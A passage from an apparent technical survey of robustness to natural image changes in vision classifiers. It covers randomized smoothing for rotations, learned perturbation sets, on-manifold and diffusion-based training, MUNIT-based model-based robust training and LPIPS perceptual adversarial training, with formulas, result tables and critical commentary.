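Later work kept the approach and tightened the bounds. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces each straight line with several joined line segments, and *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) again encloses the transformed images with linear bounds. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) describes DeepG and similar verifiers as far too slow to use during training.

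Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, reach larger networks through randomized smoothing. For rotations, they add Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy and take the most common answer. If the top class gets at least a share p_A of the answers and the runner-up at most p_B, no pixel change with an L2 size below

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the result, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64.

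Li and colleagues use this radius to extend the proof from a grid of tested angles to every rotation in between. They space the angles closely enough that each of these rotations lies within R of a tested one. They use 556 angles on CIFAR-10 and bound the distances between them mathematically. They estimate the shares from up to 10,000 noisy copies per angle, so each certificate has a 0.1% chance of error.

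Li and colleagues certified 30.4% of ImageNet test images as correctly classified under every rotation of up to 30°. Smoothing reduced clean accuracy to 46.2%, compared with 74.4% for an undefended network. Under the strongest rotation attacks they tried, the two networks scored almost the same, 37.8% and 37.0%, but the undefended network's score has no guaranteed minimum, so a better search could still lower it.

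## Perturbation sets learned from paired images

The searches and proofs described so far start from a formula for the transformation. To build the learned sets introduced in the first section, Wong and Kolter instead train a generator g on pairs of images, each pair containing an original x and an altered version x̃ of the same scene.

### How the generator learns a change

The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). An ordinary autoencoder has two neural networks. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. In the variational kind, the encoder gives a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the code, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. The conditional kind adds a second image as input, here the original x. This makes three networks:

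- **The encoder** sees both x and x̃, and gives a range of codes that describe the change between them.
- **The prior network** sees only x, and gives the range of codes it would expect for that image.
- **The decoder** takes x and a code z, and produces an altered image g(z, x).

If x shows a truck and x̃ shows the same truck in fog, the code needs to describe only the fog, because the decoder already has x. Wong and Kolter say this is why their images avoid the blur typical of variational autoencoders.

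Training maximizes

E[log p(x̃ | z, x)] − KL(q(z | x̃, x) ‖ p(z | x)),

where q is the encoder's distribution over codes, p(z | x) is the prior network's, and E is the average over codes drawn from q. Up to a constant, the first term is minus half the squared pixel distance between x̃ and g(z, x), so it rewards accurate reconstruction. The KL divergence penalizes codes that the prior network did not expect.

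Suppose the prior network gives one entry of the code a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the encoder gives it 2 and 0.5. The divergence is ½(0.25 + 4 − 1 − ln 0.25), or about 2.32. The encoder could reduce this to zero by matching the prior network's output, but that entry would then carry no information about the fog. Without a penalty on the divergence, the encoder could place its codes anywhere, and a search near the prior network's mean would mostly try codes that the decoder had never learned to use.

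The perturbation set needs only the prior network and the decoder:

S(x) = {g(μ(x) + σ(x)u, x) : ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε}.

Here μ(x) and σ(x) are the prior network's mean and standard deviation, and σ(x) multiplies u entry by entry. This is the set {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε} from the first section, with the code measured from the prior network's mean in units of its standard deviation. PGD searches over u as it would search an L2 ball in pixel space.

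Wong and Kolter choose ε by encoding a separate group of pairs and taking the greatest length of u among them. On CIFAR-10 this gives a radius of 28, about seven times the median length of 3.9, so a few unusual pairs determine the size of the set. They accept this because a set that is too small would understate the threat.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Wong and Kolter define two properties that a learned set should have. The "necessary subset" property holds if S(x) contains an image within a small distance δ of the real altered image x̃. Without it, a classifier could be robust to every image in the set and still fail on real fog. The "sufficient likelihood" property holds if x̃ has at least a certain probability under random sampling from the set. This matters for random augmentation because a corruption that is rarely sampled would rarely appear in training.

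The first theorem concerns the necessary subset property. Suppose that codes drawn from the encoder give an average squared reconstruction error of D. If some region holds half of the encoder's probability, at least one code in it must have an error of 2D or less, because otherwise that region alone would push the average above D. The KL penalty also limits how far the region can lie from the prior network's mean. Together these facts give a radius,

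ε = Br + √(K₁ + … + Kₖ),

at which the set contains an image within squared distance D/(1 − α) of x̃. In this formula, r is the radius that holds a share 1 − α of a standard Gaussian, Kᵢ is an upper limit on twice the divergence of the i-th code entry, and B is a factor that equals 1 when every Kᵢ is zero.

The second theorem bounds the average squared error of random draws from the set by D·H/(1 − α), which gives a minimum likelihood for x̃. The factor H grows exponentially with the Kᵢ and r. Wong and Kolter measured a divergence of about 69 on CIFAR-10, which makes H far too large for the bound to be useful, so the measured errors are better evidence.

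Neither theorem restricts what else the set contains. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error that is zero except for a narrow spike of height a and half-width 1/a². With a = 100, the average error under a standard Gaussian is below 0.01, but the peak error is 100. Such a spike barely affects the training loss, but an adversarial search may well find it, and the image there may no longer match its label.

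On CIFAR-10 test images, the closest member of the set had an average squared error of about 0.005 from the real corrupted image. The error was 0.029 for random members and 0.17 for the farthest members that a search found. Much of that distance is legitimate, since a set that contains both fog and pixelation must contain images far from either. Wong and Kolter judged their adversarial examples to be reasonable corruptions, but they do not report having human raters label them, as was done for the snow attack.

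The method does not need many altered copies of each image. For rotated, shifted and rescaled handwritten digits, the approximation error was about the same with one copy per digit (0.10) as with unlimited new copies (0.11).

### Twelve corruptions in training and three held out

For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter trained the generator on 12 of the 15 common corruptions at the highest severity, omitting the three noise types, which resemble Lp perturbations. They held out three further corruptions: Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Training the generator took 22 hours on one GPU, and adversarial training took another 28.

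The worst-case tests use sets of radius 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which contain the codes of a quarter, half and three quarters of the corrupted images. The length of u also roughly tracks the type of corruption. A set of radius 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out fog, frost, snow, elastic warps and glass blur.

| Training | Clean | 12 training corruptions | 3 held-out corruptions | Worst case, ε = 3.9 | Worst case, ε = 10.2 |
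|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Corrupted images directly | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial training on the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |
| AugMix | 92.0% | 68.8% | 82.9% | 34.4% | 16.8% |
| L2 noise | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 48.1% | 20.6% |

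On the held-out corruptions, training on random samples from the learned set beat training on the corrupted images by 4.6 points. Searching for the worst samples added only 0.3 points more, and it did 0.2 points worse on the 12 training corruptions. The search clearly helped only in the worst case, where it added 12 points at the larger radius.

Almost all the gain on held-out corruptions came from the generator. It can blend corruptions and vary their strength, whereas the direct training used only 12 versions of each image, all at full severity. The direct training also lowered clean accuracy by almost five points, which suggests that the network saw too few mild changes. Comparing the generator with direct training on corrupted images at all five severities would show how much of the benefit depends on the learned generator.

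The held-out corruptions are also similar to the training ones. Each comes from a category (blur, weather or digital damage) that the training set covers, and Gaussian blur looks much like defocus blur. AugMix and L2 training, which used none of these corruptions, reached about 83% on the three held-out corruptions. Their gain over standard training was two thirds of the gain from adversarial training on the learned set. The result is therefore weak evidence about coverage of a new category of damage.

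The two methods trained on the learned set have an advantage in the worst-case columns because the test searches the same set. The paper's text makes the advantage look even larger by comparing 66% for adversarial training at a radius of 3.9 with 17.8% for direct training at a radius of 10.2. At 3.9, direct training scores 37.2%.

Wong and Kolter also applied randomized smoothing to the code instead of the pixels. With the heaviest noise they tried, they certified 39.4% of test images at a radius of 3.9, but accuracy on the held-out corruptions fell to 65.0%, below that of standard training. The certificate covers only images that the generator can produce.

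### Real changes in lighting

To model lighting changes, Wong and Kolter used a dataset of about 1,000 real scenes, each photographed under 25 different lightings, rather than digital edits like those in the color attacks described earlier. No lighting counts as the original, so they trained the generator on random pairs of photographs of the same scene. They then trained networks to label the material at each pixel, such as fabric, plastic or paper, and tested them on 30 new scenes.

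| Training | Accuracy across lightings | Worst case, ε = 7.35 | Worst case, ε = 8.81 | Worst case, ε = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting | 37.2% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 14.9% |
| Photographs under all lightings | 45.2% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 27.1% |
| Random samples from the learned set | 41.5% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| Adversarial training on the learned set | 41.7% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 35.4% |

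Adversarial training had the best worst-case accuracy at every radius, but on average it did 3.5 points worse than training on the photographs. Its worst-case advantage over training on the photographs was 1.4 points at the radius that contains half of the real lightings, and 8.3 points at the full radius. At the full radius, however, the attack begins to cast dark shadows that hide objects, so some of those errors may be unavoidable.

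Random samples from the learned set did worse than the photographs in every column, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result. Photographs under 25 lightings are already varied, and any flaw in the generator makes its samples a worse substitute. A developer who has such photographs and cares about ordinary lighting would do better to train on them directly. Wong and Kolter did not test a mixture of the photographs and the worst-case samples, which might keep the advantages of both.

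### Moving along the image manifold

A program can generate any number of pairs of clean and corrupted images, but photographing the same street in sun and in snow requires returning to the same spot when the weather changes. Unpaired translation models, covered in the next section, need only two unmatched collections of images. A third approach uses a single collection of ordinary images and learns how images of that kind vary.

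Almost every possible arrangement of pixel values looks like static. Realistic images form a thin surface, called the manifold, within the space of all possible images. A generator that turns a short code into an image can approximate this surface, so a small change to the code moves the image along it. On-manifold adversarial training searches for the small code change that most raises the classifier's loss.

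Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, trained a separate generator for each class, so that changing the code of a "5" should produce another "5". They allowed each number in the code to change by up to 0.3. This produced meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. Ordinary L∞ attacks moved images off the manifold almost at a right angle, and the point on the manifold nearest to an attacked image was nearly always the original image.

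This difference suggests that on-manifold training should improve ordinary accuracy but do little against pixel noise. Stutz and colleagues tested the prediction about accuracy on letters drawn in 1,000 fonts, where they knew the true manifold because they had generated the images themselves. On-manifold training clearly lowered the test error, especially with few training images. With learned generators, it still helped on the font images and on handwritten characters, but the benefit mostly disappeared on small pictures of clothing, where the generator was less accurate. Training on worst-case shifts, shears, scalings and rotations, which are defined by a simple formula instead of a learned generator, restored the gain on the clothing images and beat training on random versions of the same changes.

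Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, tested the second part on more detailed images. They trained StyleGAN, an image generator, on photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories. They then replaced each photograph with the closest image that StyleGAN could produce, so that every training and test image lay exactly on the generator's manifold. Their dual training added the worst-case loss under L∞ noise of 4/255 to the worst-case loss under small changes to an image's latent code. They also tested the networks on fog and snow attacks from Kang and colleagues, which none of the networks saw in training.

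| Training | Clean | L∞ noise | Code changes | Fog attack | Snow attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| L∞ noise | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% | 19.8% | 46.4% |
| Code changes | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% | 22.4% | 28.4% |
| Both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% | 31.8% | 51.2% |

Training on changes to the generator's code raised clean accuracy by more than three points but gave almost no protection from pixel noise, because the search stayed on the manifold. Training on both code changes and pixel noise kept most of both benefits and improved accuracy under attacks that neither set contains. The largest gain was on fog, 12 points over L∞ training. Fog changes color and contrast over wide areas, which small pixel noise cannot do but changes to a generator's code probably can.

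The advantage mostly carried over to the original photographs, which do not lie exactly on the manifold. On these, dual training scored 36.3% under the fog attack and 50.6% under the snow attack, compared with 23.3% and 45.9% for L∞ training. The gains were less consistent with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Adding code changes to it raised accuracy under fog from 18.1% to 30.6% but lowered accuracy under snow by a point. These tests all used optimized attacks, so they do not measure accuracy in random fog or snow.

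### Mixing the styles of different images

*Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) allows much larger changes, but only to part of the code. StyleGAN's code has coarse parts, which control features such as the pose of a face, and fine parts, which mainly control colors. Gowal and colleagues assume that the fine parts do not affect the label. To alter a photograph, they find its code, keep the coarse parts and replace the fine ones. They draw random fine parts and adjust them by gradient steps within a small neighborhood, repeating this from up to five starting points and stopping if the classifier errs.

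On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, they trained networks to detect four attributes. Accuracy at detecting smiles was 90.2% with ordinary training, 90.4% with random mixing and 92.3% with adversarial mixing. Across the four attributes, adversarial mixing beat random mixing by 0.9 to 3.1 points on ordinary test photographs. L∞ training at 8/255 lowered accuracy on all four.

So the search helped more here than on the held-out corruptions, possibly because a face generator rarely draws unusual colorings. Gowal and colleagues tested this idea with red, green and blue digits. They trained StyleGAN on collections with increasing shares of red digits, then used it to train a linear classifier.

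| Digits used to train the generator | Random mixing | Adversarial mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal colors | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| 99% red | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| 99.9% red | 53.6% | 85.0% |

Random mixing did better than the worst-case search when all colors were equally common. But when green and blue were very rare, random mixing almost never produced them, while the search kept finding them because the classifier got them wrong. A worst-case search is therefore most valuable for conditions that the generator can produce but seldom does, and it cannot help with conditions that the generator never learned.

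The assumption about labels also limits the method. Recoloring a face does not change a smile, but it could turn blond hair brown, and a hair-color classifier would then learn from wrong labels. Wong and Kolter raise the related objection that it is not obvious what such a set will contain. Paired images let a developer specify the change directly.

### Diffusion models as a source of hard examples

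Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. They can represent more varied images than the generators above, but a worst-case search takes more computation because each image requires many passes through a network. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) avoids this extra computation by keeping the usual Lp ball. It uses diffusion models to supply extra training images and useful internal features for standard adversarial training.

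Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, do search for a worst case, but they change the generator's weights instead of one image's code. Their objective is

min over w, max over θ of E[f(w, x)], subject to J(θ) ≤ ε,

where w is the weights of the model being trained, f is its loss, x is a sample from a diffusion model with weights θ, and J is that diffusion model's own training loss on real data. The limit on J stops the generator from drifting too far from the real data. A Lagrangian method, like those in the previous section, enforces it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) defines its set in the same way.

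In their main experiment, Wen and Yang forecast carbon emissions from electricity in regions and years outside the training data. Average squared error was 0.0163 with the search, 0.0271 when training on ordinary diffusion samples, and 0.0450 without diffusion samples. The search improved considerably on random sampling, but forecasting from a short series of numbers is very different from working with photographs. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) found that diffusion samples alone left a language model vulnerable to several attacks, and that adding a worst-case search made the model resistant to them.

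In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) steer a text-to-image diffusion model toward images the classifier is uncertain about. They measure uncertainty as the entropy of the class probabilities, −Σ p log p, and add its gradient to each denoising step. They generate a new batch whenever accuracy on real validation images stops improving.

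An image can have high loss but low entropy. With two classes, if a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 on one image, the entropy and the loss are both 0.69. If it gives the correct class 0.01 on a second image, the loss is 4.6 but the entropy is only 0.06. A worst-case search would choose the second image, while the entropy method would choose the first. The entropy method may be safer with a text-to-image model, because a confident "mistake" by the classifier can mean that the text-to-image model drew the wrong object.

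On ImageNet, training on 640,000 steered images gave better accuracy than training on 13 million ordinary synthetic ones. As training went on, the steered pictures of school buses changed from odd colors to unusual shapes and viewpoints, so the method kept adapting to the classifier's weaknesses. But accuracy fell when the steering was too strong, probably because it produced harmful outliers.

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also tested their classifiers on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Their best ImageNet classifier, trained only on steered synthetic images, scored 57.2%, compared with 44.6% for a classifier trained on real photographs. Most of that advantage came from using synthetic images rather than from steering them, since an earlier classifier trained on 64 million unsteered images had scored 52.5%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, their best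 classifier scored only 55.1%, compared with 82.6% for the one trained on real photographs.

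## Natural variation learned by image-to-image translation

Robey and colleagues learn how weather changes an image from two unpaired collections of photographs, such as traffic signs in sun and unrelated signs in snow. The result, which they call a model of natural variation, is a function G(x, δ) that takes an image x and a short list of numbers δ and returns the same scene under other conditions. Different values of δ might produce light snow or a blizzard. For a given image, the perturbation set is {G(x, δ) : δ in Δ}.

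### Learning snow without matched photographs

Call the clear collection A and the snowy one B. Without pairs, nothing in the data shows how a particular sunny sign would look in snow. Robey and colleagues therefore require only that the translated images, taken together, resemble collection B:

min over θ of D(P_B, G_θ # (P_A × P_Δ)).

Here P_A and P_B are the distributions of images in the two collections, P_Δ is a simple distribution for δ, θ denotes the weights of G, and D is a distance between distributions, such as the KL divergence. The expression with # is the distribution of G's outputs when its inputs are an image drawn from A and a δ drawn from P_Δ.

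This objective does not ensure that a translated image keeps its label. Suppose half the signs in each collection are stop signs and half are yield signs. A function that turned every sunny stop sign into a snowy yield sign, and every sunny yield sign into a snowy stop sign, would match collection B perfectly.

Robey and colleagues use an existing translation network, MUNIT (Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation), which adds further constraints. MUNIT has an encoder and a decoder for each collection. The encoder splits an image into a content code, meant to hold what the picture shows, and a style code, meant to hold the conditions. To add snow, MUNIT keeps the content code of a sunny image, replaces the style code with a random δ, and runs the decoder for the snowy collection. Training combines four losses:

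- **Image:** encoding and then decoding an image within its own collection should return the same image.
- **Content:** encoding a translated image should recover the original content code.
- **Style:** encoding a translated image should also recover the δ that went into it. Otherwise the decoder could ignore δ and always draw the same snow.
- **Realism:** a second network tries to tell translated images from real ones, and the decoder tries to fool it.

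None of these losses uses labels, and a network that consistently swapped the two signs could in principle satisfy all four. Robey and colleagues show samples in which translation preserves the digits and signs, but they do not report having human raters check this.

The code δ has eight numbers for German traffic signs and ImageNet and two for small digit images, each between −1 and 1. MUNIT is trained on codes drawn from a standard Gaussian, and only about 5% of eight-number Gaussian codes fall within these bounds. Classifier training therefore leaves out most of the codes that MUNIT learned to use, possibly including those for the heaviest weather.

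The quality of G also affects the classifier's accuracy. Robey and colleagues saved copies of one MUNIT model at eight points in its training and trained classifiers with each. After ten training steps the model produced only noise, and the classifier trained with it did about as well as one trained without it. Classifier accuracy rose as the model improved.

### Three training algorithms

Once G is ready, its weights stay fixed while the classifier trains. Robey and colleagues propose three algorithms, each of which adds the loss on altered images to the loss on the original:

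- **Model-based robust training (MRT)** uses worst-of-k search over δ.
- **Model-based adversarial training (MAT)** runs k steps of PGD on δ, starting from δ = 0.
- **Model-based data augmentation (MDA)** draws k random values of δ and trains on all k images, without a search.

In most experiments k is 10 for MRT and MAT and 3 for MDA.

Robey and colleagues describe MRT as choosing the worst draw for each image, but their pseudocode compares draws by their total loss over the batch. Suppose a batch has two images. The first draw gives them losses of 3.0 and 0.2, and the second gives 1.0 and 1.5. The first draw has the higher total, so MRT keeps it for both images, and the second image trains at a loss of 0.2 even though the other draw gave it a loss of 1.5.

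The difference grows with batch size. If losses vary independently across 64 images, choosing the worst of ten draws for each image raises the average loss by about 1.5 standard deviations, while choosing the worst of ten whole batches raises it by about 0.2. MRT as published is therefore close to random sampling, and only MAT searches image by image.

### Search compared with sampling

The main comparison covers seven changes of conditions. For house-number digits (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), Robey and colleagues sorted real photographs by brightness and contrast. A digit image, for example, counted as dark if its average pixel value was below 60 out of 255 and as bright if it was above 180. CURE-TSR, another traffic-sign dataset, has simulated weather. For each change, the classifier was trained on labeled images from the first condition and tested on the second. The translation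 model G was trained on unlabeled images from both.

| Change | Ordinary training | L∞ training | MRT | MDA | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, dark to bright | 30.5% | 36.2% | 70.9% | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| SVHN, low to high contrast | 55.9% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 74.1% | 55.2% |
| GTSRB, dark to bright | 40.3% | 34.7% | 50.4% | 48.3% | 64.8% |
| GTSRB, low to high contrast | 44.5% | 41.9% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 55.1% |
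| CURE-TSR, clear to snow | 52.0% | 53.0% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 72.3% |
| CURE-TSR, clear to haze | 57.2% | 50.9% | 72.5% | 70.0% | 74.6% |
| CURE-TSR, clear to rain | 62.6% | 62.3% | 75.2% | 73.7% | 75.3% |

Training on G's images helped in all but one of the 21 cases, often by 15 points or more. The gains on SVHN and GTSRB are especially useful evidence because the test images are real photographs. However, brightness and contrast are easy to change by formula, and the comparison lacks a classifier trained on such edits. The comparison includes ADDA, a domain adaptation method that also uses the unlabeled images from the second condition, but ADDA did worse than ordinary training on six of the seven changes, so beating it is weak evidence.

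MRT and MDA never differ by more than 2.5 points, as expected if MRT is close to random sampling. MAT is less predictable, trailing MRT by almost 19 points on bright digits and leading it by 14 on bright traffic signs. Robey and colleagues suggest that MAT suits data with a single difficult source of variation, while sampling suits data with many kinds of conditions. This does not explain the reversal, since both tests involve only brightness.

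In a separate experiment on bright digits, MAT's accuracy fell from 81.9% with one gradient step to 75.7% with ten, while MRT's rose slightly from 81.2% with one draw to 82.6% with ten. The paper lists the same brightness change in its main comparison, but MAT with ten steps scored only 52.2% there. The paper does not explain this difference, so small gaps between the methods deserve little weight.

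All these tests measure average-case accuracy on images from the second condition. Robey and colleagues did not search for the worst δ at test time, the setting in which Wong and Kolter found the clearest benefit from adversarial training.

Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), reports another version of these experiments, in which MRT with one random draw generally did slightly better than MRT with ten. Robey concludes that varied training images may matter more than adversarial ones. But if MRT chose whole batches, this comparison barely tests a worst-case search.

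In one experiment in the thesis, every handwritten 0 in the training set had a red background, and every other digit had a blue one. On test digits that all had red backgrounds, an ordinary classifier scored 9.8%, the share of zeros in the test set, so it had apparently learned that red means 0. A translation model trained on the same images learned to change the background color. Sampling from this model at random, once per image, raised accuracy to 97.5%.

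### From mild weather to severe weather

Developers may have photographs of light snow but none of a blizzard. CURE-TSR is suited to testing this situation because it grades each effect from level 0 (none) to level 5 (severe). Robey and colleagues trained G on unlabeled images at levels 0 and 2, and trained the classifier with MRT on labeled images at level 0. The two comparison methods were trained on labeled images at both levels.

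| Effect | Ordinary, level 3 | MRT, level 3 | Ordinary, level 5 | L∞, level 5 | MRT, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 86.5% | 88.0% | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 55.2% | 83.9% | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Loss of color | 87.9% | 90.5% | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 72.7% | 80.7% | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

MRT did best on every effect at level 5, although it had fewer labels. On severe haze it gained about 23 points over ordinary training, but ordinary training was a weak baseline for haze, scoring only 55.2% at level 3, where L∞ training reached 83.8%. MRT's gain over L∞ training on severe haze was about 17 points.

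The thesis version gives every method the same labeled images, from levels 0 and 1. At level 5, MRT with ten draws raised accuracy on snow from 52.8% to 68.4%, on haze from 51.2% to 60.4%, and on faded colors from 69.5% to 80.6%. Accuracy on rain barely changed, from 80.4% to 81.6%. At level 2 the benefit mostly disappeared, and accuracy on faded colors fell from 88.4% to 85.0%. So MRT helps most when conditions are much worse than in the training data.

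MAT did poorly in this version, with 63.3% accuracy on severe rain, 17 points below ordinary training. It had the best rain score in the seven-change comparison, so the ranking of search and sampling can change even within one group's experiments on one dataset.

### New classes, new datasets and two changes at once

A translation model could be reused if it learned snow in general rather than snow on particular objects. To test this, Robey and colleagues trained G on ten ImageNet classes and their corrupted versions from ImageNet-C. They then used G with MDA to train a ResNet-50 on 50 other classes.

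| Corruption | Ordinary training | AugMix | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20.9% | 1.1% | 31.1% |
| Contrast | 41.1% | 0.7% | 50.0% |
| Brightness | 26.9% | 0.6% | 53.0% |
| Fog | 8.7% | 29.1% | 24.6% |
| Frost | 16.3% | 29.5% | 36.0% |

MDA beat ordinary training on all five corruptions, so the learned effects carry over to new objects. The comparison with AugMix is much less reliable. On snow, contrast and brightness, AugMix scored below the 2% expected from random guessing among 50 classes. Its top-5 accuracy was also below chance. A classifier that had learned nothing would score close to chance, so there was probably a fault in the training or evaluation, such as mismatched class labels.

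AugMix beat MDA on one of the two corruptions where AugMix's scores are plausible and lost on the other. It won on fog by 4.5 points without training on any fog images, even though MDA used a model trained on ImageNet-C's own fog.

These scores also cannot be compared with ordinary ImageNet-C results, because G indirectly brings the benchmark's own corruptions into training. Short programs produce these corruptions, so Robey and colleagues could also have trained on the programs' output directly to measure how much accuracy is lost by using G's learned version instead.

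They next used G on datasets it had not been trained on. With MRT, a model that learned to change brightness on German traffic signs raised accuracy on CURE-TSR signs from 47.6% to 73.0%. Another model, which learned to turn blue backgrounds red on handwritten digits, raised accuracy on Japanese characters from 47.9% to 89.1%.

Snow transferred less well. MDA raised accuracy on snowy CURE-TSR signs from 52.0% to 62.2% with a snow model learned from ImageNet, and to 74.5% with one learned from CURE-TSR itself, so the ImageNet model gave a little under half the gain. Different programs generated the snow in the two datasets, and real snow could differ from both.

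Robey and colleagues also combined two models by applying one to the output of the other:

G(x, δ) = G₁(G₂(x, δ), δ).

| Combined change | Ordinary training | MDA |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, higher brightness and higher contrast | 54.9% | 67.2% |
| ImageNet, higher brightness and lower contrast | 13.6% | 49.9% |
| ImageNet, higher brightness and snow | 53.3% | 58.3% |
| ImageNet, higher brightness and fog | 50.3% | 58.8% |
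| ImageNet, lower contrast and fog | 8.4% | 23.2% |

MDA improved accuracy on every pair of changes, although training included no image with both changes. The ImageNet tests used only the two mildest levels of corruption. The formula uses the same δ for both models, so the two effects cannot vary independently. If one value of δ produces heavy snow in the first model and slight brightening in the second, the set may contain no image with heavy snow and strong brightening. Separate codes δ₁ and δ₂ would allow every combination, but the space to search would be larger.

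In all these experiments, G learned from the same kind of change that appeared in the test. The tests introduced a stronger change, a different set of objects, another dataset or a combination of two known changes. None of them has a held-out family by the definition used here. For example, they don't measure how a snow model affects robustness to blur.

### From a worst-case search to an invariance constraint

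*Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021), by the same three researchers, applies learned translation to data from several sources, such as hospitals that stain tissue slides differently. The classifier must then work at a hospital that supplied no training data. The starting point is again a worst case, now over all possible sources e:

min over f, max over e of E[L(f(xᵉ), y)],

where xᵉ is an image as source e would record it. The researchers assume that sources differ only through a function G(x, e) that leaves the label unchanged. They then require the classifier to give the same answer for x and G(x, e). Under this requirement every source has the same loss, so the inner maximization disappears.

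Exact agreement is too strict in practice, so they allow a small average disagreement:

min over f of E[L(f(x), y)], subject to E[d(f(x), f(G(x, e)))] ≤ γ for every e.

The distance d is the KL divergence between the two sets of class probabilities, which makes the constraint similar to the penalty that Yang and colleagues used for rotations. A Lagrangian method of the kind described earlier adjusts the constraint's weight λ during training:

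λ ← max(0, λ + η(D − γ)),

where D is the disagreement measured on the current batch and η is a step size. On ColoredMNIST, a set of digits whose colors mislead the classifier, this adjustment mattered a great deal. Accuracy on the hardest part was 63.5% with the adjustable weight and 27.2% with a fixed one.

The training algorithm measures D at randomly drawn style codes and doesn't search for harmful ones, so it loses the worst-case protection of the original objective. For example, with γ = 0.025, the value used for ColoredMNIST, a disagreement of 2.5 on 1% of the codes and zero on the rest would exactly meet the limit.

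Here MUNIT trains on the pooled images from all training sources instead of separate clear and snowy collections. It learns to map this pool back to itself, which exposes it to the variation between sources. The theory assumes access to the true G, but *Model-Based Domain Generalization* reports strong results with a learned approximation.

The largest improvement on real images was on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting cancer. Robey reports that accuracy under the unseen conditions was 73.3% with ordinary training and 94.8% with the constraint. Robey also ran a comparison that the earlier brightness experiments lacked, replacing MUNIT's images with standard edits such as random changes of brightness, contrast and color. The edits also worked well, but the learned model worked best.

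Robey attributes the improvement on Camelyon17 to the model's ability to vary color and brightness, which also differ among the training hospitals. The new hospital may therefore differ from the training hospitals in the same ways they differ from one another. Results were less striking on datasets whose sources differ in other ways. On FMoW, a collection of aerial images, accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 52.3%. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, accuracy on unseen sketches rose from 74.8% to 85.2%, but accuracy on unseen paintings fell from 83.2% to 80.6%.

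## Training against a bound on perceptual distance

The translation models in the previous section need example photographs of each new condition. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this requirement with perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which uses the perceptual perturbation set introduced in the first section.

### Distance between activations

The distance that defines this set is Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which Richard Zhang and colleagues published in 2018. It compares what two images produce inside a convolutional network. Each layer of such a network turns the image into a grid of positions, with a list of numbers, called activations, at every position. One number might respond to vertical edges and another to patches of green. Laidlaw and colleagues compute the distance in four steps:

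1. Run both images through the network and record the activations at several layers (five for AlexNet).
2. At each position, scale the list of activations to an L2 length of 1.
3. Divide the numbers in each layer by √(wh), where w and h are the width and height of its grid, and join all the layers into one long vector φ(x).
4. Take the straight-line distance between the two vectors, d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

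Suppose one position has activations (3, 4) for the first image and (4, 3) for the second. Scaling turns them into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. If the layer has 8 by 8 positions and nothing else differs, the LPIPS distance is 0.28/8, or 0.035. If all 64 positions differ in this way, the distance is 0.28. AlexNet's recorded activations are never negative, so its five layers cannot give a distance above √10, or about 3.16.

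Zhang and colleagues also learned a weight for each kind of activation from human judgments. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out these weights because LPIPS works well without them.

In the neural perceptual threat model, the adversary can choose any image within an LPIPS distance ε of the original. This approximates the set of all imperceptible changes, which nobody can compute. The model is not meant to cover changes that people can easily see, such as heavy snow, thick fog or a 180° hue rotation, even when the label stays the same.

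### The human study

Laidlaw and colleagues used the crowd-worker study described earlier to compare LPIPS with human vision. Workers gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs of images. The alterations came from seven attacks, each at three sizes: L∞ noise, L2 noise, stAdv warps, ReColorAdv, an attack on JPEG compression, and two new attacks bounded by LPIPS. The study also included identical pairs as a check, and workers called only 4.1% of those different.

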